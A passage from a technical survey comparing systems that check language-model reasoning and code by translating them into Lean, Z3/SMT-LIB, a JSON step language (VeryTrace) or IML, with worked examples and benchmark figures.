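Zhai and colleagues describe the step from their representation to Lean as a "straightforward" projection, in which each construct becomes the corresponding Lean term, but report that it took more of their effort than anything else, including several months of work. It also slowed every later change, because they had to regenerate and recompile the Lean files after adding a rule. They eventually stopped developing Visored, with the 22 problems unsolved, and began a successor.

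According to the main text, the median Lean output is about 250 times as long as a hand-written proof. The appendix seems to compare the output with the Visored input instead, since its largest ratio, about 24,800, comes from six lines of controlled English that became 148,889 lines of Lean. That file contains 37,416 named lemmas. A few very long files raise the mean ratio to about 1,170, far above the median.

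Most of this length comes from simplification. Visored reduces every formula to a standard form so that its rules need to recognise only one version of each expression. This is quick inside Visored, but to justify the result in Lean, the translator writes out every small rewriting step as a separate lemma. Changes of number type also add length, as in the lemma about 9 + (−0).

The generated files also depend on a 46,000-line library of about 3,600 theorems and lemmas. Visored generated many of the statements with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the coding agents Claude and Codex then proved them one at a time. Different proofs can reuse the library, but every new kind of step needs both a new case in the translator and a new Lean proof.

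According to Zhai and colleagues, Lean has no simplifier that can use facts such as x ≠ 0 the way Visored's does, so the translator has to spell out the steps. Their example suggests that this is not always necessary. The hand-written Lean proof of the equation with 18x⁸ consists of two standard commands, the first of which uses x ≠ 0 to clear the denominators. Zhai and colleagues also attribute much of the trouble to not having found a good way to organise the generated proofs, and they are working on a denser format that groups several steps together.

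Translation into Lean is more plausibly "straightforward" for statements than for proofs. Once the types are explicit, "s is a real number and 6s² = 2(6t²)" has an obvious Lean counterpart. It is harder to reproduce in Lean the solver's justification for each step, but a translator could leave most of that out. For the two cubes, it could generate the theorem and the four "Then" claims in order, and let Lean's own tools or a language model find the proofs in between. The kernel would check those proofs. Because each written claim would still appear in the Lean file, the prover could not replace the whole argument with a different one, as happened to parts of the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof of each claim might still not use the reason given in the text.

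## VeryTrace: reasoning steps written as checkable instructions

Visored handles only mathematics, but people also want to check a model's reasoning about routes, family relations or tax rules. VeryTrace, a system from 2026, has a model rewrite each step of its reasoning as an instruction with named inputs and a stated result. A program recalculates the arithmetic, and a language model judges most of the rest. An earlier system, Proof of Thought, shows the problems that can arise when a model has to write in a language it has never seen.

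### Proof of Thought and the cost of an unfamiliar language

In *Proof of Thought*, Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions by writing a small logical program in a domain-specific language based on JSON, a common format for structured data. A deterministic translator passed the program to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of statements true together. Z3 returns "sat" if such values exist and "unsat" if none exist.

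One question was whether the high jumper Javier Sotomayor could jump over the head of an average giraffe. In simplified form, the model's text amounts to:

```json
{
  "knowledge_base": [
    "jump_height(sotomayor) == 2.45",
    "height(giraffe) == 5.5"
  ],
  "verifications": [
    "jump_height(sotomayor) >= height(giraffe)"
  ]
}
```

The three statements cannot all be true, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the system correctly answers no.

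The system outputs yes whenever Z3 returns "sat", which means only that the claim is consistent with the listed facts. If the model had left out the giraffe's height, Z3 could have assigned a height of 2 metres, and the answer would have been yes. This rule probably contributed to the errors in the main test, which used 1,000 questions from StrategyQA, a collection of questions that require unstated background knowledge. The model produced a runnable program within three attempts for 82.4 per cent of the questions. When the right answer was no, the system answered yes 54 per cent of the time.

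The same researchers and six others then had models write SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers like Z3, instead of the JSON language. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that every change to a home-made language means reworking the parser and the instructions to the model, and that faulty programs are hard to debug. It also reports that SMT-LIB took fewer attempts and far fewer tokens, but gives no figures.

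The project's software still supports both languages, and ProofOfThought's *Benchmarks* (2025) compares them using GPT-5, with about 100 questions from each collection:

| Questions | JSON: ran | JSON: correct | SMT-LIB: ran | SMT-LIB: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 96% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| ConditionalQA | 89% | 76% | 100% | 83% |
| StrategyQA | 86% | 68% | 100% | 84% |
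| FOLIO | 94% | 76% | 99% | 69% |

The "correct" columns count a program that failed to run as a wrong answer. Among the programs that ran, the JSON versions were right 79 per cent of the time on StrategyQA and 85 per cent on ConditionalQA, close to the SMT-LIB figures of 84 and 83. (The failed programs may have belonged to harder questions, which would raise JSON's figures.) On this evidence, an unfamiliar language mainly causes programs to fail to run, which a user can at least see. These figures contradict ProofOfThought's home page, which describes JSON as easier for models to produce correctly. The model also needs a 546-line description of the JSON language, according to ProofOfThought's *Backends*, much as Claude needed a manual for Visored.

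A model can still mistranslate a problem when it writes in a familiar language. On FOLIO, the logic stories that Kim and colleagues also used, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 94.5 per cent of questions correctly in prose but only 50 per cent when it wrote SMT-LIB for Z3. Ganguly and colleagues therefore looked for warning signs in the generated code by having a model write several programs for the same question and measuring how much the grammar varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, one such measure separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The same measure scored only 0.54 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on ProofWriter, so developers would need to test it on their own model and task before relying on it.

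### The VeryTrace language

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) also uses its own JSON-based language. This takes extra work, but it requires the model to specify what each step depends on and what it changes, which ordinary prose leaves vague.

A VeryTrace text has a context and a list of steps. The context contains facts that are true at the start, assumptions that stay true throughout, and constraints. An invariant constraint must hold after every step, while a goal constraint needs to hold only at the end. The text also includes a state, a list of variables with their current values, such as a robot's position or the money left in an account.

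Each step has one of four types:

- ASSUME brings in a premise from the context.
- COMPUTE assigns a value to a variable, as in `x = x + 1`, and states the result.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion from named premises by a named rule. One rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B". A rule called "direct" covers any inference that the others don't fit.
- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

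A program carries out some of the checks, and a second language model, the auditor, carries out the others:

| Check | Carried out by |
|---|---|
| Each step has the required fields and relies only on facts and earlier steps | Program |
| A COMPUTE step gives the stated result | Program |
| A constraint written as an expression holds | Program |
| A constraint written in words holds | Auditor |
| An ASSUME step fits the context | Auditor |
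| A DEDUCE step follows from its premises by the named rule | Auditor |
| The final answer follows from the steps | Auditor |

The auditor sees one inference at a time, with its premises and its rule, and judges only whether the conclusion follows. This is a narrower question than whether a whole page of reasoning is correct.

If a check fails, the system sends the first model the failed step and the reason it failed, and the model revises its reasoning. This can happen up to five times. After the fifth failure, the model revises its answer once more, and the system returns that answer without checking it.

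### A trace with two errors

Suppose a 90-litre tank contains 20 litres of water. A pump adds 13 litres a minute for 6 minutes, and then a worker takes out 30 litres. Can this be done without spilling any water, and how much is left? In a simplified layout, a model's reasoning might become:

```text
fact_1  The tank holds 90 litres and contains 20.
fact_2  The pump adds 13 litres a minute for 6 minutes.
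fact_3  A worker then takes out 30 litres.
state   level = 20, rate = 13, minutes = 6, taken = 30

step_1  COMPUTE   added = rate * minutes   result 68   from fact_2
step_2  COMPUTE   level = level + added    result 88   from fact_1, step_1
step_3  COMPUTE   level = level - taken    result 58   from fact_3, step_2
step_4  DEDUCE    58 is less than 90, so no water spills
                  rule: direct             from fact_1, step_3
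step_5  CONCLUDE  No water spills, and 58 litres are left.
```

The program multiplies 13 by 6, gets 78 and reports that step 1 is wrong. It passes steps 2 and 3 because it starts each calculation from the values stated in the previous step, and 20 + 68 is 88.

The model then corrects the multiplication. The level now rises to 98 litres and falls to 68, and step 4 becomes "68 is less than 90, so no water spills". Every calculation is right, but the tank cannot hold 98 litres. The capacity appears in a fact, but the context has no constraint that the level must stay within it, so the program cannot catch the error. The auditor might notice that step 4 compares only the final level with the capacity.

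The missing line is `level <= 90`, marked as an invariant. With that line in the context, the program tests the level after every step and reports the 98 at step 2. If the translator had marked the line as a goal constraint, the program would have tested only the final 68 and passed it. Even the invariant would not have helped in the first version, because the wrong multiplication kept the level at 88. This is one reason to check the reasoning again after each repair.

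### Extracting the context first

A model that translates a chain of reasoning may leave out whatever the reasoning left out. For example, if the reasoning never mentions the level during pumping, the model may not add a constraint on it, because the translation can be coherent without one. Zhong and colleagues therefore divide the translation into two stages. First, one model reads only the problem and writes down the context, and is told not to solve anything. A translator then receives the problem, this context and the reasoning, and writes the full VeryTrace text.

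The first model can still miss the constraint, since it has to infer that "without spilling" means `level <= 90` at every moment. But its mistakes no longer depend on the argument being checked. The two stages are therefore more independent than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where any misreading in the first stage carried over to the second.

The separation guards against omissions better than against additions. The translator's instructions, which the paper reprints, tell it to combine the extracted context with any further assumptions and constraints in the reasoning. If the reasoning contains "assume the worker starts taking out water before the tank is full", that assumption is added to the context. The auditor then checks the ASSUME step against a context that already contains the assumption. The axioms GPT-5 invented in Kim and colleagues' second stage were additions of this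 kind. A fixed program could compare the context before and after translation and show a user every new line.

To measure the effect of writing the context and the steps separately, Zhong and colleagues compared the two-stage version with one that wrote both in a single stage. On 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the two-stage version solved 27 and the one-stage version 26. On small planning tasks, the two-stage version succeeded in 94.7 per cent and the one-stage version in 88.4 per cent. On 150 puzzles about family relations, the two-stage version solved 104 and the one-stage version 106. Only the planning difference is large enough to suggest a benefit, and planning is also where forgetting a constraint, such as a blocked square, does the most harm.

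### Results on three kinds of problem

The main experiment used all 30 AIME problems and 300 planning tasks, in which a model must guide a robot across a grid around obstacles. It also used CLUTRR, a collection of short stories from which a model must infer how two people are related. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next wrote the reasoning. One of the Qwen versions, called Thinking, specialises in long reasoning.

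Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with plain step-by-step answers and with two other checking methods. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to test its own draft. In Natural Program, it writes deductive steps with explicit premises and checks them. The table gives the better of these two as "best rival":

| Model and task | Plain | Best rival | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 3.3% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
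| Llama, planning | 8.7% | 13.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama, CLUTRR | 36.7% | 44.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen Instruct, AIME | 53.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen Instruct, planning | 40.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen Instruct, CLUTRR | 27.0% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen Thinking, AIME | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen Thinking, planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen Thinking, CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The large gains for the two weaker models are hard to interpret. VeryTrace always used Qwen Thinking to extract the context, translate the reasoning and audit it, so Llama received comments from a much stronger model. Only the last three rows compare the methods with the same model in every role.

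In those rows, only the planning result is convincing. VeryTrace succeeded in 268 of 300 planning tasks, compared with 210 for the best rival and 181 for the plain model. On AIME, VeryTrace solved 27 problems, the best rival 26 and the plain model 25, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

On CLUTRR, VeryTrace nearly doubled the plain score but did no better than Chain-of-Verification. The paper reports a sample of 1,048 stories, but all the CLUTRR percentages in its main comparison correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 300. If the sample was 300, VeryTrace got 210 right and Chain-of-Verification 211.

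VeryTrace also uses far more computation than a plain answer, since it may translate and audit the same problem five times. The comparison doesn't include asking a model several times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gain on planning problems may come from the extra attempts.

### What the executed checks contribute

In another test, Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks of calculations and constraints with model audits and kept everything else. All the figures are for Qwen Thinking:

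| Task | With executed checks | With model audits only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Planning, small grid | 98% | 99% |
| Planning, medium grid | 91% | 84% |
| Planning, large grid | 82% | 77% |
| CLUTRR | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The executed checks seem to help on the larger grids, where plans are longer and a model must track more positions. But even without them, the system succeeded in about 87 per cent of planning tasks on average, compared with 60 per cent for plain answers. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the explicit steps, the audits and the retries.

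How much a program can check depends on the task. On AIME, a program handled 81 per cent of the calculation checks but only 11 per cent of the constraint checks. On the large grids, the shares were 71 and 36 per cent. On CLUTRR, they were 3 and 1 per cent, so a model did almost all the checking.

Even in a planning task, a program might not check every change of state. In one example from the translator's instructions, a robot facing east turns left, and its direction changes from 0 to 3. This is labelled a DEDUCE step, so the auditor approves the new number. A later COMPUTE step can then start from a value that no program has calculated. If the turn were written as arithmetic, such as subtraction modulo 4, a program would check it.

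### Errors in translation and in the verdict

An executed check tests the translated step, so it cannot detect an error that the translator silently corrected. If the model wrote that 13 × 6 is 68 and the translator changed this to 78, the check would pass.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether better translations went with more accurate verdicts. They ran the system on 400 large-grid tasks and had another model score each translation from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the prose. The average was 7.72 where VeryTrace's verdict on the reasoning was right and 7.55 where it was wrong. They conclude that better translation goes with more reliable verification, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the scores, which themselves came from a model. On their scale, 7 or 8 means "mostly faithful with minor omissions, additions, or rephrasings", so a translation that left out the line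 about the tank's capacity could still score that high.

A direct test of VeryTrace's verdicts is more useful. It used the school-arithmetic part of ProcessBench, the collection from which FaithformBench took its steps. VeryTrace accepted 9.7 per cent of the faulty chains of reasoning and rejected 11.4 per cent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 chains were faulty, VeryTrace would accept about 10 faulty chains and 797 sound ones, so the share of faulty chains would fall from 10 per cent of the original set to a little over 1 per cent of those accepted. It would also send about 100 sound chains back for repair.

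Retrying weakens this filter, as it does for translations into Lean. If the verdicts are independent, at least one of five faulty attempts will pass about 40 per cent of the time. School arithmetic is also close to the best case for VeryTrace because a program can recalculate so much of it. Nobody has published the corresponding rates for planning or family relations. The main experiment's accuracy figures don't give these rates because they combine answers that passed the checks with answers returned after the last failure.

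### Wider coverage without a proof

VeryTrace does not produce a proof a kernel could check, so a user has to trust the translator and the auditor. The "direct" rule allows any inference the auditor accepts, and the auditor may make the same errors as the model that wrote the reasoning, particularly if they are the same model.

The executed checks also cover only particular numbers. A COMPUTE step can confirm that the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but the claim that the average of 1 to n is (n + 1)/2 for every n would need a DEDUCE step. A proof assistant can prove the general claim, as in the earlier worked example.

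VeryTrace accepts problems that would take a great deal of preparation in Lean. In a CLUTRR-style story, for example, Ana takes her brother's daughter Eva to the zoo. To prove in Lean that Eva is Ana's niece, someone would first have to define the family terms and write down every rule connecting them. VeryTrace's auditor can interpret "niece" without those definitions. The same language also covers competition mathematics and robot routes, with no new library for each subject. This trade-off may suit someone who wants fewer wrong answers across many subjects, but it doesn't suit someone who needs certainty about a particular answer. Zhong and colleagues plan to pass more of the DEDUCE steps to solvers or Lean-style provers.

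### VeriCoT: giving the deductions to a solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) had already used a solver to check deductions. A model translates each step into SMT-LIB, and Z3 checks whether the step follows from what the system has accepted so far. This is stricter than Proof of Thought's test, which checks only whether a claim is possible. If the step doesn't follow, the model proposes extra premises from the source document or from common sense, and Z3 checks whether they are enough.

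In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one reasoning step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. Z3 cannot derive this until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues write that this premise would contradict the step if it were wrongly given as "at most 15". But an age of 12 satisfies both conditions, so Z3 would find no contradiction. The system should instead report that the step lacks support, which would still alert the user to a problem.

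With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 45 per cent of reasoning chains passed this strict test on ProofWriter, 25 per cent on biomedical questions and 15 per cent on questions about tax law. Answers whose reasoning passed were right more often than answers overall, by 18, 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. When the system could not add premises, only 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent passed, which shows how often ordinary reasoning relies on unstated premises.

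A false assumption can also enter through the added premises. VeriCoT lists them in English so that a reader who knows no logic can object to them. On the tax questions, a model judge rated 84 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable. A careful reader should question the rest, about one in six, even though Z3 accepted the deduction.

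## PastaLean: one Python program turned into a provable and a runnable version

VeryTrace and VeriCoT both rely on a language model to translate reasoning into a form that a program can check. PastaLean, a system from October 2026, instead uses a fixed program to translate each function in a Python program into two Lean functions, one for proofs and one for running. Either a person or a model may have written the Python program.

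Gupta and colleagues built PastaLean mainly for the small scripts that AI agents write during a task, for example to calculate a figure or run a numerical experiment. If the script is wrong, the agent's conclusion is probably wrong too. Agents discard most of these scripts, so only the few behind the final answer need a proof.

### From a Python function to a theorem

A user or a model states what a function should do in a contract, written in Python inside the function itself. One of the paper's examples, shown here with a variable renamed, adds up the numbers from 0 to n:

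```python
def sum_to_n(n: int) -> int:
    Requires(n >= 0)
    Ensures(2 * Result() == n * (n + 1))
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        Invariant(2 * s == i * (i - 1))
        s = s + i
    return s
```

`Requires` is a condition on the input, and `Ensures` is a condition on the return value, written `Result()`. `Invariant` is a condition that must hold at the start of every round of the loop. When the loop reaches i, it has added the numbers from 0 to i − 1, and twice their sum is i(i − 1). The proof needs the invariant because the number of rounds depends on n, so no finite list of cases covers every possible number of rounds.

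Python's own parser first turns the text into a syntax tree, in which `s = s + i` is an assignment with an addition inside it. PastaLean writes the tree out as JSON. A separate component then works out the type of each variable from how the program uses it, and adds the type to the JSON. Finally, PastaLean applies a fixed rule to each kind of node in the tree, and the rule for a loop calls the rules for its parts. Without the invariant and some type labels, the result is:

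```lean
def sum_to_n := fun (n : Int) ↦ (do
    let mut s : Int := 0
    for i in pyRange (n +ₚ 1) do
      s := s +ₚ i
    return s : Id _)
```

The symbol `+ₚ` means addition by Python's rules, and `pyRange` is a Lean version of Python's `range`. The contract becomes a theorem about this function:

```lean
theorem sum_to_n_spec :
    ⦃⌜n ≥ 0⌝⦄ sum_to_n n ⦃⇓s => ⌜2 *ₚ s = n *ₚ (n +ₚ 1)⌝⦄
```

This form is a Hoare triple, which consists of a condition before the program runs, the program itself, and a condition after it runs. Here it means that if n is at least 0, `sum_to_n` returns a total for which 2 × total = n(n + 1).

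A Lean tool reduces the theorem to three claims about the loop:

- The invariant holds at the start, where i and the total are both 0.
- Each round preserves it. Adding i to the total turns i(i − 1) into i(i − 1) + 2i, which is (i + 1)i, the invariant for the next round.
- It gives the promised result at the end. After the last round the next i would be n + 1, so twice the total is (n + 1)n.

Lean's arithmetic tools can prove all three.

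Translating Python to Lean can also lose a contract. *Transpiling and Verifying Python in Lean 4*, a set of July slides by Gupta, Markopoulos and colleagues (2026), shows an earlier theorem for the same function in which the postcondition is simply `True`. The Python contract contained the right formula, but the theorem put no restriction on the total, so it would also have held for a function that returned total + 1. The October version includes the formula.

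### Where the two Lean versions differ

For `sum_to_n` the two Lean versions do the same arithmetic, because the function uses only whole numbers. Other programs produce larger differences:

| In Python | Version for proofs | Version for running |
|---|---|---|
| `float` | Exact fraction, or a real number if the program uses functions such as square roots | Floating-point number |
| `list` | Linked list | Array |
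| `print` | Adds a line to a stored record of the output | Prints the line |
| `@cache`, which saves results for reuse | Ignored | Saves the results |

The choice between lists and arrays affects only speed. The version for proofs uses linked lists because the Mathlib theorems it needs are stated for them, but a program must step through a linked list from the start to reach an item. On a loop over 30,000 items, the linked list was about 134 times slower than the array. A prime-counting program finished only 1 of its 32 test cases in time with linked lists, and all 32 with arrays.

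The difference in numbers can change the answer. The July slides include a Python function about two colliding objects with masses m1 and m2 and velocities v1 and v2. The collision adds j to one object's momentum and takes j from the other's:

```python
def momentum_conserved(m1, v1, m2, v2, j):
    assert (m1 * v1 + j) + (m2 * v2 - j) == m1 * v1 + m2 * v2
```

PastaLean turns this into a theorem about exact fractions, which Lean proves because j cancels. The theorem is correct about the physics, but it doesn't always hold for the Python program. If both masses are 1, the velocities are 0.1 and 0.2, and j is 0.7, Python gets 0.3 on the left and 0.30000000000000004 on the right, so the assertion fails.

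An error in the seventeenth digit rarely matters in physics, but it can change a program's decision. For example, if a program approves two payments only when `0.1 + 0.2 <= 0.3`, the version for proofs approves them but Python rejects them.

Comparing the runnable version with Python would not reveal this problem, since both use floating-point numbers and refuse. The mismatch is between the two Lean versions, and Gupta and colleagues say they do not prove that these behave alike. The same rules generate both versions, and only a few lines differ in the paper's printed example, so a reader can compare them by eye. But the tests run only the runnable version, while the theorems are about the provable one.

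Infinity needs special treatment too. Python programmers often start a search for the smallest value with `best = float('inf')`, but no fraction is infinite. When PastaLean runs such a program with exact numbers, it uses 10³⁰ instead. This works unless every value in the search is larger than 10³⁰, in which case the program wrongly returns 10³⁰. For proofs, PastaLean has a separate number type with a true infinity, because a proof with 10³⁰ in its place could require showing that every number is at most 10³⁰, which is false.

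### What is proved and what is only tested

To prove that PastaLean always preserves a program's meaning, its developers would need complete formal definitions of both Python and Lean, which they say they do not have. Instead, they rely mostly on differential testing, the method Amazon's engineers use for Cedar. They ran about 230,000 test cases through both the runnable Lean version and CPython, the standard implementation of Python, and compared the outputs.

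The tests are necessary because Lean often has an operation that looks the same as Python's and behaves differently:

| Expression | Python | Lean or Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 7 // −2 (division, rounded) | −4 | −3 |
| 7 % −2 (remainder) | −1 | 1 |
| round(2.5) | 2 | 3 |
| [1, 2] + [3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [4, 6] |

PastaLean has its own version of each operation, which matches Python's behaviour. If a translation rule used Lean's version by mistake, the code would still compile, because both versions return a value of the right type. The claim in the July slides that "if it type-checks against our runtime, the translation is faithful" is therefore too strong.

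Differential testing also found bugs that nobody had noticed by reading the code. PastaLean did not recognise some unusual space characters when splitting text, and in certain operations it limited the size of integers, which Python does not do. The developers added a permanent test for each bug. More than 550 such tests now run whenever someone builds the library.

Lean proofs cover some parts of the translator. One set shows that PastaLean's arithmetic on ordinary numbers is the same as Lean's own, so proofs about Python programs can use Mathlib's theorems. Another shows that no variable is left undefined when PastaLean moves a nested function outside the function that contains it, as it has to do. A third shows that when the type component merges two possible types, the result allows every value that either type allowed. The rules that infer a type from Python code have no such proof.

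These theorems rule out particular kinds of mistake, but none covers the behaviour of a whole translated program. The paper's main text calls the translator "independently verified", a stronger claim than the appendices support.

### What the coverage figures leave out

Gupta and colleagues measured coverage on three collections of programming problems, using the correct Python solution to each:

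| Collection | Problems | Lean version compiled | Problems with a usable test | Test cases that matched Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 151 (92.1%) | 143 | 7,007 of 7,007 |
| LeetCode | 2,589 | 2,391 (92.4%) | 2,238 | 208,736 of 215,126 (97.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 476 | 469 (98.5%) | 454 | 10,213 of 10,213 |

These are high figures for a language as flexible as Python. Some of the programs that failed to compile have no single Lean type. For example, the HumanEval function `split_words` returns a list of words for some inputs and a number for others. After the developers added one type hint to each of the 13 HumanEval programs that had failed, all 13 compiled.

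The match rates count only programs that compiled, and only test cases whose input and expected answer the developers could write directly in Lean. They dropped any case that contained a dictionary, an object or Python's `None`. A compiled Lean version and at least one usable test were available for 86 per cent of the LeetCode problems, 87 per cent of the HumanEval problems and 95 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems. The dropped cases matter because PastaLean's default mode can mistranslate some values, including dictionaries and objects.

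The figures also don't measure how many programs Lean can prove useful properties of. PastaLean's automatic proof search completed the proofs for 8 of the 164 HumanEval problems. For five harder examples, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the contracts and proofs, and a person checked them. Some programs compile in a form that is nearly useless for proofs. The paper's first example is a recursive sorting function, and Lean cannot automatically prove that it terminates. PastaLean therefore marks it as `partial`, which lets Lean run the function but prevents proofs from using its definition.

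### Could a language model do the translation?

Gupta and colleagues argue that the translation has to be deterministic because a language model might turn incorrect Python into correct Lean. FaithformBench found this kind of silent correction in translated reasoning steps, so the worry is reasonable. Suppose `sum_to_n` used `range(n)` by mistake and left out n. A model could recognise the function's purpose from its name and contract and write a Lean loop that includes n. Lean would then prove the contract even though the Python program returns the wrong sum.

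*PyVeritas* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses a language model to translate Python into C, because C has better checking tools. A bounded model checker then searches the C program for failures in runs up to a set length. If the language model fixed a bug while translating, the checker would miss it, though the bug would remain in the Python program the user plans to run.

PastaLean's rule for `range` cannot make this repair because it does not depend on the function's name or purpose. That protects the user more than determinism does, because a deterministic translator whose rule wrongly included the endpoint would repair the mistake in `range(n)` every time. Determinism does make such a fault easier to find, since the rule would also add an extra number in correct programs, where ordinary tests would expose it.

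To see whether a fixed translator was worth building, the developers also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to translate the Python solutions directly. It made five separate attempts at each problem, with no error messages to learn from:

| Result | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt compiled and passed every test | 75.4% | 52.5% |
| All five attempts did | 62.8% | 31.4% |
| At least one attempt did | 87.2% | 74.9% |
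| Test cases that matched, among attempts that compiled | 99.5% | 98.3% |

PastaLean was clearly more reliable than this model under these conditions. But most of the model's failures were programs that did not compile, and an agent that could read Lean's error messages would probably fix many of them.

The comparison does not test the argument about silent correction, because all the Python programs were correct. The same setup could test it if someone planted a bug in each program, had both PastaLean and a model translate the faulty version, and compared the Lean output with the Python output. A silent correction would show up as a difference between the two.

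### When the fixed translation repairs a bug

The PastaLean paper accepts that its translation rules may contain errors but considers it "highly unlikely" that an error would turn incorrect Python into correct Lean. This is plausible for accidental errors, because a random fault in the translator would have to cancel the programmer's mistake exactly. Such a fault would more often break a correct program, whose proof would then fail.

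But some differences between Python and the generated Lean are systematic. Python behaves in several ways that regularly surprise programmers, and the Lean version sometimes does what the programmer expected instead. The program below comes from the paper, except for the contract. Suppose the programmer wants to change a copy of a counter and leave the original at 0:

```python
class Counter:
    def __init__(self):
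        self.count = 0
    def inc(self):
        self.count = self.count + 1
    def get(self):
        return self.count

def demo():
    Ensures(Result() == 0)
    a = Counter()
    b = a
    b.inc()
    b.inc()
    return a.get()
```

In Python, `b = a` gives the same counter a second name instead of copying it, so both calls to `b.inc()` also change `a`. The function returns 2, which breaks the contract.

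By default, PastaLean treats an object as a plain value, like a number. In the Lean version, `b` is therefore a separate copy, and the function returns 0. Lean can then prove the contract even though the Python program violates it, through a mistake that Python programmers often make. Lists, dictionaries and sets can cause the same problem.

The default makes sense because plain values are much easier to reason about, and the translation is correct as long as each object has only one name, which the developers say is common in the scripts they target. In the July slides, Gupta and colleagues said that a program with two names for one object would produce an error, "never a silent bug", but the October paper reports that this program returns 0.

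The paper addresses this problem with an optional mode, enabled with `--heap`, in which the Lean program keeps an explicit table of objects, each with an address. The variable `a` holds an address and `b = a` copies it, so both names refer to the same counter. The function then returns 2, as in Python, and nobody can prove the false contract.

Proofs in heap mode must track which objects a function changes. PastaLean uses separation logic for this, in which a contract describes only the objects the function touches and the rest stay unchanged. Functions that use no shared objects keep their simpler form.

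Heap mode helps only if the programmer turns it on, and one who thinks `b` is a copy has no reason to. A simple scan could warn the user whenever a program gives a changeable object a second name, though it would raise some false alarms. Running both versions would also expose the problem, because Python returns 2 and the default Lean version returns 0. PastaLean converts about 100 short programs a second, so a user could run this comparison on every script that needs a proof instead of relying on the benchmark results.

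Other differences can hide mistakes in a similar way:

- Python stops with an error if a program adds 1 to the text "a". If PastaLean cannot determine the types in advance, the Lean version returns `None` and carries on.
- If a special kind of account has its own method for calculating a fee, Python uses that method. PastaLean may use the general account's method, because it chooses from the declared type of the variable.
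- A line that uses an unsupported library becomes a placeholder that does nothing. This is harmless for a line that only writes to a log, but a line that changes the data would lose its effect. PastaLean does warn the user about these placeholders.

### A wrong contract stays wrong

PastaLean translates the contract by the same rules as the program, so a mistake in the contract carries over into the theorem. As in the earlier worked example, if a model misreads the request and writes both the program and the contract from that misreading, Lean will prove that they match. Gupta and colleagues leave it to the user to check that the contract is right.

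PastaLean has users write contracts in Python partly to make this check easier, since a developer who knows Python may not be able to read Lean. Models, especially small ones, also write Python better than Lean. The drawback is that an error in a shared translation rule affects both the program and its contract. If a function returns `x // y` and its contract says `Result() == x // y`, the theorem is true however PastaLean translates `//`. Only a comparison with Python itself would show that the rule was wrong.

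A contract can also be correct but too weak. One of the five harder examples is `count_up_to`, which returns the prime numbers below n. Its contract includes these three promises:

```python
Ensures(len(Result()) <= n)
Ensures(all(2 <= p for p in Result()))
Ensures(all(p < n for p in Result()))
```

The contract requires the result to have at most n items, each at least 2 and less than n. It doesn't require the items to be prime, and an empty list would meet it, as in the earlier sorting example.

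The real program finds primes with an inner loop that crosses out the multiples of each prime. The published proof uses `True` as the invariant for this loop, so it doesn't depend on anything the loop does. Without the loop, the function would return every number from 2 to n − 1 and still meet the contract. The developers say they chose contracts that were worth proving, and this one would catch an outer loop that ran one step too far. But a user who saw a proof attached to a prime-finding function would expect it to cover more than the size of the returned numbers.

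The contract for another example, `double_the_difference`, is much stronger because it repeats the whole calculation. The function adds up the squares of the odd positive numbers in a list, skipping any number that Python prints with a decimal point. The Lean version accepts only lists of integers, so the theorem is true but does not cover the inputs that the decimal-point test was meant to handle.

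## CodeLogician and TorchLean: one text that is both run and reasoned about

PastaLean turns a Python program into one Lean version for proofs and another for running, and nobody has proved that the two behave alike. A single text can serve both purposes if a computer can run it and a prover can interpret it as definitions in logic. Two systems from early 2026 take this approach. CodeLogician, from the company Imandra, analyses ordinary software, and TorchLean analyses neural networks.

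### From Python to IML

*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model translates Python into the Imandra Modeling Language (IML). IML is a subset of the programming language OCaml in which a function's result depends only on its inputs and calling it changes nothing else. Mathematical functions have the same property, so ImandraX, Imandra's reasoning engine, can treat an IML program as a set of equations. If a program defines `double x = x + x`, the engine can replace `double 3` with `3 + 3` anywhere. This would be unsafe if `double` also changed a variable that another line uses.

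Most Python programs change variables, so the model has to restructure them. A loop becomes a function that calls itself, and an account with a changing balance becomes a function that takes the old balance and returns the new one. ImandraX then checks the types, the names and whether every function finishes. A function that never finishes can make the logic inconsistent. For example, the definition `f x = f x + 1` would imply that 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved. If ImandraX rejects the text, the model revises it and tries again.

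This IML function, adapted from the paper, calculates a discount:

```ocaml
type customer = Standard | Premium

let discount customer amount =
  if amount > 100 then
    (match customer with Premium -> 20 | Standard -> 10)
  else
    (match customer with Premium -> 10 | Standard -> 0)
```

An OCaml programmer would recognise this as ordinary code. ImandraX can run it on one order or reason about all orders at once.

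### Proofs, counterexamples and regions

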